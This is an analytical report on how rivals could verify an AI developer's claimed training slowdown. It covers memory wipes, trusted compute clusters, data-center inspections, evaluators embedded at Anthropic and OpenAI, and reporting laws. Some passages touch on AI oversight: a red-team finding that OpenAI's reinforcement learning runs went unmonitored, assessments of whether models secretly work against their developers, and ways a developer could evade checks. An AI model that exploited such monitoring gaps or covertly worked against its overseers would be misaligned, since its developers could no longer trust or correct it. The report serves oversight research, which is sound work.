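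Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the firm's first experiments with wiping memory on Nvidia H200 hardware. Amodo set a one-millisecond deadline for an answer. The main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recalculating a missing number took at least 65,536, so a cheat would answer too late. From the measured speeds, Amodo estimates that wiping one compute tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks, and could take more than 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disks included. The disk in the experiment was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte.

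A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of the developer's computing time, which might be tolerable. A 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a scheme in which wipes every few minutes would erase each new checkpoint before the developer could finish copying it to its inference servers. Amodo is far from achieving this. The firm plans to study partial wipes and data centers that store disks away from the compute trays.

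A wipe also has to cover every connected machine at once, or the developer could keep a checkpoint by moving it to a machine that isn't being wiped. The method is still new, and Amodo Design had to correct its first published wipe times because they left out part of a security requirement.

### Who runs the computer that sees the secrets?

Recomputation and taps both depend on a secured computer that handles the developer's real records, so the developer must trust it not to leak them and the rival must trust its results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes combining a data center that both sides have verified with special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers being checked, and describes this as possible within a few years, given a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

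Cankaya would avoid the need for shared trust by putting at least three small clusters inside the developer's data center. The developer trusts one, the rival trusts another, and a third party trusts a third, and each comes from a different supply chain. All of them receive the same records, and nothing leaves until their answers agree. The answers are very short, ideally just confirmation that the hashes passed, so a rigged machine has little room to hide information in them. It could still leak one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

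Each side could use ordinary AI chips that it does not fully trust. A simple device that it does trust would send the chip the inputs but not the output the developer claimed. Without that output to copy, a rigged chip could produce the right answer only by doing the calculation.

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar system, called CIVET, which analyzed radiation readings from warheads on hardware simple enough to inspect fully and gave the inspectors only a pass or a fail. But repeating a model's work takes much more complicated machinery than reading a radiation detector, and the AI version would have to work at many sites. Keeping a secured cluster in every data center keeps the records on site but gives the developer more places to guard. These clusters need little computing power because they process only a sample and no customers are waiting for the results.

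### Check only inference, or limited training too?

Researchers disagree about which kind of cluster to build verification systems for first. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, would begin with inference-only verification and add verified training later. Lui notes growing interest in this order but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference-only verification.

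The technical case for starting with inference is strong. A checker can test one reply without repeating the thousands before it, the traffic is light, and a group of a few hundred chips is small enough to enclose. Developers also have their own reasons to make inference repeatable, and DeepSeek has done so for V4. Training lacks most of these advantages. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that, unless AI itself greatly speeds up their research, developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work under its restrictions, if such methods exist.

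A cluster restricted to inference can't train anything. This suits a treaty that stops all training, since these tools would let closed data centers switch back on, as David (in Somerville) points out. But the developers that slowed down in 2026 intend to keep training. As Lui explains, training verification could confirm that a run stayed below an agreed number of FLOP, though it is arguably more demanding.

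Inference-only checks could still help a developer that continues training if it put only some of its clusters under them. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company that is holding back uses 51% of its compute for customers and 11% for classifiers that detect misuse. If it ran both on monitored clusters, a rival that accepted its figure for total compute would know that at most 38% was left for everything else, including capabilities research. The company that isn't holding back could put only about a quarter of its compute under the same checks without giving up some of its research. This method is less precise than an auditor's figure for capabilities work, but it doesn't require anyone to classify research projects.

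The checks, however, show which model ran but not what people used it for. A permitted model could write research code or produce training data and still pass every test. To rule this out, the developer would have to show that the requests came from real customers, and billing records are better evidence of that than hashes. The checks are better suited to a waiting period, which depends on which model is used. A checker could recompute samples from the clusters that serve a developer's own researchers and confirm that those clusters ran only models whose waiting period had ended.

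Even the inference-only approach is far from ready. *Fides*, an open-source testbed for a tap of this kind, reports Amodo's grading of the 17 engineering workstreams needed. Only four were active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track. The field is also small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on these methods, counts just over 100 researchers and engineers there. One useful development is a test cluster of H100 servers run by the startup Lucid Computing. According to Amodo Design, a government-funded red team tries to break the prototypes there, controls the test plan, and publishes failures as well as successes.

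### What could one developer install alone?

A developer could start using nearly all of these methods immediately, but it can't by itself give a rival a reason to trust the equipment.

| Method | What the developer can do alone | What a hostile rival would still want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashed job records | File hashes with an auditor | A computer it trusts to repeat the sampled jobs |
| Signed chip reports | Turn on features its chips already have | Confidence in the chip's maker, or a separate processor it has vetted |
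| Bandwidth limits | Rewire the clusters that serve customers | A look at the cabling, and assurance that it stays that way |
| Network taps | Install commercial taps and publish the hashes | Its own processors checking the hashes |
| Power readings | Publish meter data | Its own meters, and an estimate of what each job should draw |
| Memory wipes | Run them on a schedule | To choose the seeds and time the answers itself |

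How much the right-hand column matters depends on the rival. An American competitor that uses the same Nvidia chips already trusts Nvidia with its secrets, so it might accept a signed chip report that the Chinese government would dismiss. A foreign government would want to help build or choose the hardware, and would want guards or inspectors to protect it afterwards. Cankaya assumes that someone must physically watch any such system for the foreseeable future, because no seal or sensor can rule out tampering by a capable state.

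A developer could also offer one of its clusters as a trial site. Baker and colleagues suggest running pilots through voluntary commitments by companies. A rival invited to bring its own tap would learn more from such a trial than from any specification. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, so a trial on one cluster should be affordable.

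Filing hashes is the cheapest measure listed and the only one that loses value with delay. A checker can challenge old hashes years later, using equipment not yet built and better software for spotting forgeries. Because the developer decides what to log, this wouldn't expose a run it left out. But the developer would have had to invent any false records at the time, without knowing which ones a checker would later recompute.

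## What do inspectors and resident evaluators add?

People on site can notice things that nobody wrote down and that therefore don't appear in an audit of job logs or a file of hashes. An inspector in a data center can establish which machines are there and whether they have power. An evaluator who works among the staff can find out what the researchers planned to do with the machines and whether the plan changed. But the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in late 2026 work in offices. Their main job is to judge whether the companies' models are safe, and nobody has clearly asked them to confirm a slowdown.

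### What an inspector can see in a data center

An inspection would start with the developer's list of its machines, giving each one's serial number and position. A server usually holds eight H100s, so 100,000 chips fill about 12,500 servers. The inspector picks 300 entries at random and looks for each machine. If 1% of the entries are false, because the servers never arrived or have since gone elsewhere, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

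1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A developer that claims restraint has more reason to leave chips off the list than to add ones that don't exist, so the inspector should also pick racks on the floor and check that they appear on the list.

Power is even easier to check. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, by Epoch AI's figures, and nothing when it is switched off. If a developer says it has shut down a building, an inspector can check that claim for that day in a short visit. To cover the days between visits, the inspector can put numbered seals on cabinets and network cables. A broken seal shows that someone has been inside, but technicians replace faulty parts all the time, so the developer would need a repair log that explains each broken seal.

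Inspectors can't tell which computation is running by walking through a data center. A server doing reinforcement learning looks the same as one answering customers, and a screen in the control room shows only what the operator's software reports. A visit announced a week ahead is still good enough for counting chips, because moving thousands of servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms, takes trucks and days of work. But it is nearly useless for catching a training run, which the developer can stop in seconds and restart from the last checkpoint after the inspectors leave. The chip count is still useful because it gives an auditor a total that the developer's job records have to add up to.

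A developer may not be able to offer even this much on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so they would need permission from the cloud companies, which have their own secrets and often serve other customers from the same buildings.

Interviews can help inspectors learn what the machines were used for. AI Frontiers suggests questioning employees about their work, as inspectors do at nuclear plants and banks. An inspector might pick a large computing job from the records, ask the engineer responsible what it was for, and ask a colleague the same question separately. If ten people know that a project is mislabeled, and each has an independent 10% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Interviews will become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because there may be no engineer who remembers a job that an AI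 agent launched.

### The evaluators who arrived in late 2026

Outside reviewers used to see much less. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a report Anthropic had written about its own risks, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review.

METR, the nonprofit that employs them, has since gained more access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October and interviewed about 15 of its staff. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути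 «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

Altman had promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would get employee-like access too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scope of each assignment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research published its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

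| Assessor | Access | Question | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | How serious the risks are, and how well Anthropic manages them | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from one training run | Whether models misbehaved in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
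| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | The same, with extra restrictions on what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | The same, and nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
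| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | How to monitor and debug training runs | Goodfire will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans broader access for a second assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final.

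The assessors did win some useful rights. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. A rival could then learn, for example, that an evaluator asked for the compute records and didn't get them. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. At Anthropic, METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

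The evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are less of a problem than they might appear. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers compute costs and provides equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

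### Are they there to confirm a slowdown?

The job Amodei gave evaluators could include confirming a slowdown. They are to verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. A promise to delay a training run is a commitment, so METR could presumably check whether Anthropic kept one. The four assignments at OpenAI all concern how models behave or how well the company monitors them, and none involves checking whether OpenAI is developing more slowly than it could.

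METR might still learn by accident when OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run stopped and restarted, because its work on that run involves sampling checkpoints and outputs. This would only work if those samples carry reliable dates, and it is unclear whether METR could publish them. Transluce would have more trouble reporting a waiting period like Anthropic's, because it may publish nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally.

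METR has shown that a few people with good access can find things that a company's announcements leave out. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The two testers found that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at all when the test began, though an outsider reading only about OpenAI's safeguards could easily have assumed they were.

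METR's November assessment of Anthropic came closest to a check on pace. Its staff saw internal figures on training compute and headcount. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration. An outsider with a published compute total could not have established this. But the central estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

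A rival would need the evidence to choose between those figures, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." For that assessment, it could redact anything non-public. Its October terms allow redactions only in narrower categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, so later reports may include more evidence. They will probably still contain few compute figures, because Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

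Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that verification is the right priority. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence about risk. This is a good objection to asking an evaluator whether a company is "safe", but a much weaker one to asking whether Anthropic started a large pretraining run in December, because that question has a yes-or-no answer once someone has defined "large".

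Evaluators are also better placed than most outsiders to judge whether the developer would otherwise have started the run. METR's staff were at Anthropic through most of October, when a company planning to begin pretraining in November would have been reserving chips and preparing data. If METR examined any such preparations and signed a statement that they were real, that statement would be better evidence of deliberate delay than anything Anthropic could write about itself.

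### How far the bank examiner comparison goes

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, and Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. But METR lacks the powers of American bank examiners and the public regulators they work for. A bank can't choose its examiner or withhold its books, and the regulator can order it to change its practices.

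Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

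Gyges wrote in September, before the terms were public. Anthropic has since given up its veto over publication, but METR still stays only as long as Anthropic wants it there. Six evaluators are better than two and a half, but they still can't closely follow the work of the more than 100 employees Anthropic planned to move into safety and security in November alone.

METR's published work makes the charge that it is too friendly look weaker. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, it said the evidence was inadequate and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions to their later review, even though it had the right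 to block the entire review. These signs are encouraging, but METR did not reach a conclusion in either case that would have badly damaged Anthropic. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. METR meets that standard, but its research depends on access that companies can take away.

Unlike bank examiners, METR publishes its findings, which makes it more useful to rivals in this respect. Examiners report to their regulator and keep most of what they find confidential, so a competing bank learns very little from them. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would probably say so, and rivals would decide for themselves what that meant.

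### Can employees speak freely?

Interviews help only if the staff can answer honestly, and an episode at OpenAI gives reason to doubt that they can. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

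The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can have a good reason to tell an evaluator something and still break a rule by doing it. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator, and they will probably be more careful about what they say when the next one interviews them.

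Five weeks later, the new assessors arrived under strict rules about talking to employees and publishing what they say. According to NPR, Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantial. Mowshowitz quotes another rule, under which Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined.

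An approved list has some merit because it gives employees a channel that nobody should later punish them for using, which the three researchers apparently lacked. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But a rival would most want an evaluator to hear from someone like an engineer who knows that a suspended run has quietly restarted, and that engineer would have to let the company know before saying anything useful. Anthropic's instruction to treat evaluators like colleagues is more promising, provided the staff believe it.

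### The case for letting rivals inspect the whole company

Whole-Lab Inspection, which AI Frontiers proposed in August, would go much further. American and Chinese inspectors would have physical access to each other's frontier AI companies and data centers. They could also read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and compute measurements. AI Frontiers compares this access to what a company's head of information security can see.

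The proposal's great advantage is that it needs no new technology. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of the computing jobs they run. The companies would let the inspectors read these records. The inspectors could sort the jobs by size, ask what the biggest were for, and use AI agents to search years of messages for anything suspicious. They could also track how much compute goes to internal inference, how long agents work without supervision, and what skills a company's training data is meant to teach.

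Resident inspectors could also answer questions that narrower checks can't. They could read the discussion behind a project instead of guessing from its label whether it is safety research. Old schedules and messages would show whether a company had really meant to start a run in November. To cheat, a company would have to keep its code, its chip use and the conversations of everyone involved consistent with a false story while foreign inspectors sat in the same building. Each government would send its own people, so neither would have to trust an evaluator that the other had picked.

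Many skeptics of a slowdown think states would never agree to verification that exposes their secrets, and that the technology to protect those secrets is not yet secure against a state that can physically tamper with the chips. Whole-Lab Inspection avoids the tampering problem by using human inspectors. AI Frontiers argues that the secrets are already leaking through staff who change jobs, hackers and bribed insiders, so inspectors would learn little that a determined state couldn't already get.

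That reply is the weakest part of the proposal. Stealing a few secrets slowly and at some risk is very different from receiving a complete, current and searchable copy of everything. Companies act as if the difference matters. Anthropic would not let an American nonprofit publish most of its best evidence, because other developers might learn from it. Chinese inspectors could read the same evidence in full. Governments might be even more reluctant, and either government could classify its most important project to keep inspectors out.

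AI Frontiers is also too confident that catching forbidden training would be "largely trivial". Employees who know that foreign inspectors read their messages can talk in person or on private phones, and the company's administrators run the systems that produce the logs. Filing hashes would help protect the logs. Still, hiding a large project from resident inspectors would be far harder than hiding it from an auditor who sees only job records. AI Frontiers seems right that two governments could verify a slowdown with today's tools if both badly wanted one, though no two governments seem to want one that badly yet, as the skeptics argue.

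A single developer can't carry out the proposal alone, because it can't make a foreign competitor accept inspection in return. AI Frontiers does describe a unilateral start, in which the United States slows its own companies and offers China a reciprocal audit. According to AI Frontiers, China would have a strong incentive to accept, since reckless development in either country could endanger both.

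### Who chooses the evaluator?

For now, developers choose who evaluates them. Anthropic selected METR, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The screening is sensible, but a foreign government could suspect that it also keeps out anyone likely to cause trouble.

METR's connections would reassure some governments and worry others. It has a contract to advise the European AI Office, which should help EU officials trust it. It also receives money from the British government's AI Security Institute and belongs to an American government consortium and a California cybersecurity task force. A Chinese official might reasonably see it as aligned with rival governments, however honest its staff are.

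In the earlier Bayes example, a foreign government that starts with a 10% belief in the slowdown reaches 50% after seeing evidence that a sincere developer could produce 90% of the time and a cheat only 10%. If the evidence is a clean report, and the government thinks an evaluator chosen by the developer would clear a cheat half the time, its belief rises only to

0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 17%.

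Putting one of its own nominees on the team could bring the figure back toward 50%.

Cotra suggests a different way to rely less on the evaluator: publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers could then check the evaluator's reasoning and notice if a company had hired a lenient one. They would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying. Scientists in the same field can usually accept relying on that trust, but a hostile government may not, and redactions leave it with even less evidence to check.

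Joint selection would deal with the suspicion. A developer could list ten qualified organizations and let the foreign government pick one. Or each side could name one member of a three-person team and agree on the third, from a neutral country, and the team would publish only what all three will sign. The pool of candidates would be small because few people understand frontier training well, and many who do have friends or former colleagues at the developers. The developer would also be admitting someone a rival had chosen, which risks espionage.

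A narrow question would reduce that risk. The team might only have to establish whether any job larger than 10²⁵ FLOP ran on certain clusters in December or January. It could probably do so from job schedules, power readings and a few interviews, without reading any research code. But its answer would cover only the clusters the developer had disclosed.

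## Does reporting training runs to a government reassure rivals abroad?

A government can compel developers to disclose information that an evaluator can only request, but so far this has done little to reassure rivals abroad. As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the main state laws require developers to report training runs. The European Union does require this, but its officials must keep most of what they learn confidential.

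### What American law has required

The United States had a reporting rule for less than 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, told companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, whether planned or under way, along with their security measures and safety test results. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

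In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter and having them cover runs planned for the next six months. Under that rule, a summer filing would have given officials a dated record of Anthropic's plan to start pretraining in November. But the department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reports were confidential in any case, so a foreign rival couldn't have read them.

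The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it only determines which models and developers the law covers. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't require either group to state how much compute it used or announce that a training run has started. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models would fall just outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

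Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the summaries cover risk rather than training runs, and the law restricts them to staff who need to see them and exempts them from public records requests.

The law's ban on false statements is its most useful part for a developer claiming restraint. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, lying about the wait would be illegal. But Anthropic could drop the wait by publishing a new framework and a justification, much as it dropped its pause commitment in February.

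The penalty is also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation from losing such a case.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law and, like it, doesn't require developers to report their training runs. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. An Illinois law that takes effect the same month will require independent audits from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

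### Washington's voluntary arrangements

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 is about testing finished models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities under the order. Officials use these benchmarks to decide which models the order covers, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The government can then have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

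Officially, developers can refuse. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress nevertheless calls the result, in effect, a secret licensing system. It notes that the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework is not public, and several lawsuits seek to force its release.

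A foreign government can see that Washington is able to hold back an American model, but it can't see the rules. It also can't learn how fast developers are training, because the review starts only once there is a model to test. A developer could pass every review on time while training its next model as fast as it can.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, doesn't mention reporting compute. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

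The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord refers vaguely to future laws and that Amodei described it as only "a start". The companies had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). A rival should watch the outside audits. If the signatories asked their auditors to check training runs as well as safety controls, they would have much of what a slowdown needs, but the accord doesn't include such checks.

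### The European duty to notify

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan the size of a large run in advance, so the notice should often arrive before the run ends, and perhaps before it starts. The developer must also document the training compute and time, and the Commission's AI Office can request these records.

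The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which is large enough for its board to take seriously.

An American developer that notifies the European Commission is already reporting to a foreign government, one that often argues with Washington about technology companies. That could make the Commission a more credible witness in Beijing than any American agency. But the Commission would learn little about a slowdown from the notice alone. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example pass the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within three days, and a notice that a model has passed it doesn't show whether the run used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or fifty times as much. And because the duty to notify applies to models for the European market, a developer might never have to report a model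 it keeps for its own researchers.

| Rule | Threshold | What officials learn about compute | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Planned and current training runs, and very large clusters | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | That a model has passed or will pass the threshold, and its training compute on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
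| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | No total required | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | No total required | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Cyber capability, on classified tests | No public requirement | None for declining to take part | In force, with the framework secret |
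| White House accord | None | Nothing | None | Voluntary |

### What China's rules reveal

American rivals would learn no more from China's rules. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of registered services and the companies behind them. The assessment focuses on training data and keeping forbidden content out of the answers. The rules don't apply to models that the public can't use, so a company can train a model and use it internally without appearing on the public list.

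China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration will give Chinese officials more information about what leaves the country. The controls create no new record of a training run in China for a model that stays there, because it is not an export.

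### Why a confidential report fails to convince

When a developer reports to its own government in confidence, a rival abroad knows only that the developer was required to report, or that officials say they received something. In August, a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about delaying Astra. A reader in Beijing would want to know what the US government would have done if OpenAI's account had been false.

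Reporting training runs to a government may not reassure rivals abroad, because that government may also benefit from keeping them secret. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues that companies can say they have slowed down while continuing internally, and that research by states is also hard to monitor. It cites the agreements that the Defense Department announced on May 1 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified military networks. Those agreements cover the use of models and don't show that anyone is training one in secret, but they give the military a reason to hide what the models can do. A foreign government can't easily tell how far that secrecy extends.

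A public fight with its government may not convince rivals abroad that a company is independent. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary labeled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, saying the decision would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Fudan University treats the restrictions as part of the company's branding. If Chinese officials see the dispute the same way, then even though it was real and expensive, it won't persuade them that Washington would expose a false report by an American company.

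Even a mild suspicion of this kind does a lot of damage. In the earlier example, strong evidence raised a foreign government's belief in the slowdown from 10% to 50%. Now suppose that government sees a one-in-five chance that Washington would cover for a cheat, in which case the cheat always gets a clean report. A cheat's overall chance of one rises from 10% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%, and

belief = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.28) ≈ 26%.

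A Chinese official who believed that an American developer had slowed down could still doubt that the US government would let the slowdown last. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary who leads the AI talks with China, said on September 8 that the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. Trump has resisted a slowdown for the same reason.

Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television argued in a post that if the United States wants to discuss rules, it must first prove that they work equally well against American companies. The post, quoted by the Center for American Progress, singled out Anthropic and called for investigations and third-party audits. The Center thinks the United States has mostly met this demand, citing investigations by state attorneys general, the coming audits in Illinois, and Washington's having restricted American models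 more than Chinese ones. This assessment is too generous, because the audits won't begin until 2028 and Washington can hardly prove that its federal framework works while keeping it secret.

### Turning a domestic report into a foreign signal

The simplest step is for a developer to publish each notice it sends to the European Commission, including the date and planned compute, which it can do without anyone's permission. It could also ask the Commission to confirm that it received the same document. The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules protect the developer's trade secrets, so the developer should be able to waive much of that protection. A competitor or foreign government could then compare the dates with the company's announcements, but still couldn't tell whether the developer had left out a run.

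Regulators could also publish totals that don't identify any company, such as the number of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP reported each quarter. This would work badly for a developer that slows down alone. Only a few companies train models that large, but a fall from five runs to four still wouldn't show which one had stopped. The totals would be more useful for a group of developers that had agreed to slow down together.

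Government safety institutes could pass reports on training runs to one another. Ten governments, including the United States, Britain and the EU, launched a network of these institutes in November 2024. Its members exchange methods and test results and have tested models jointly, but China doesn't belong to it. A British institute's confirmation of a report would probably help reassure Japan or France. China would want to see the records itself or have them sent to its own institute.

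A serious penalty for false reports would help, and a developer can arrange one without a new law. Under the general federal false-statements law, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can face up to five years in prison, even for a voluntary report. For example, an executive could file a signed statement with the Commerce Department that the company had begun no pretraining run above a stated size since November, and would personally risk prosecution if they knew it was false.

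But federal prosecutors decide whether to charge a company over a false statement, so a rival that expects Washington to protect the company won't give the threat much weight. Liability to several authorities is more convincing. California protects employees who report violations of its law to federal authorities or to the state attorney general, who doesn't answer to the president. A company might then be able to hide a false statement only if its staff stayed silent and two governments that often disagree both failed to act. The developer could extend its liability by filing the same statement in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels.

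### The US–China incident channel

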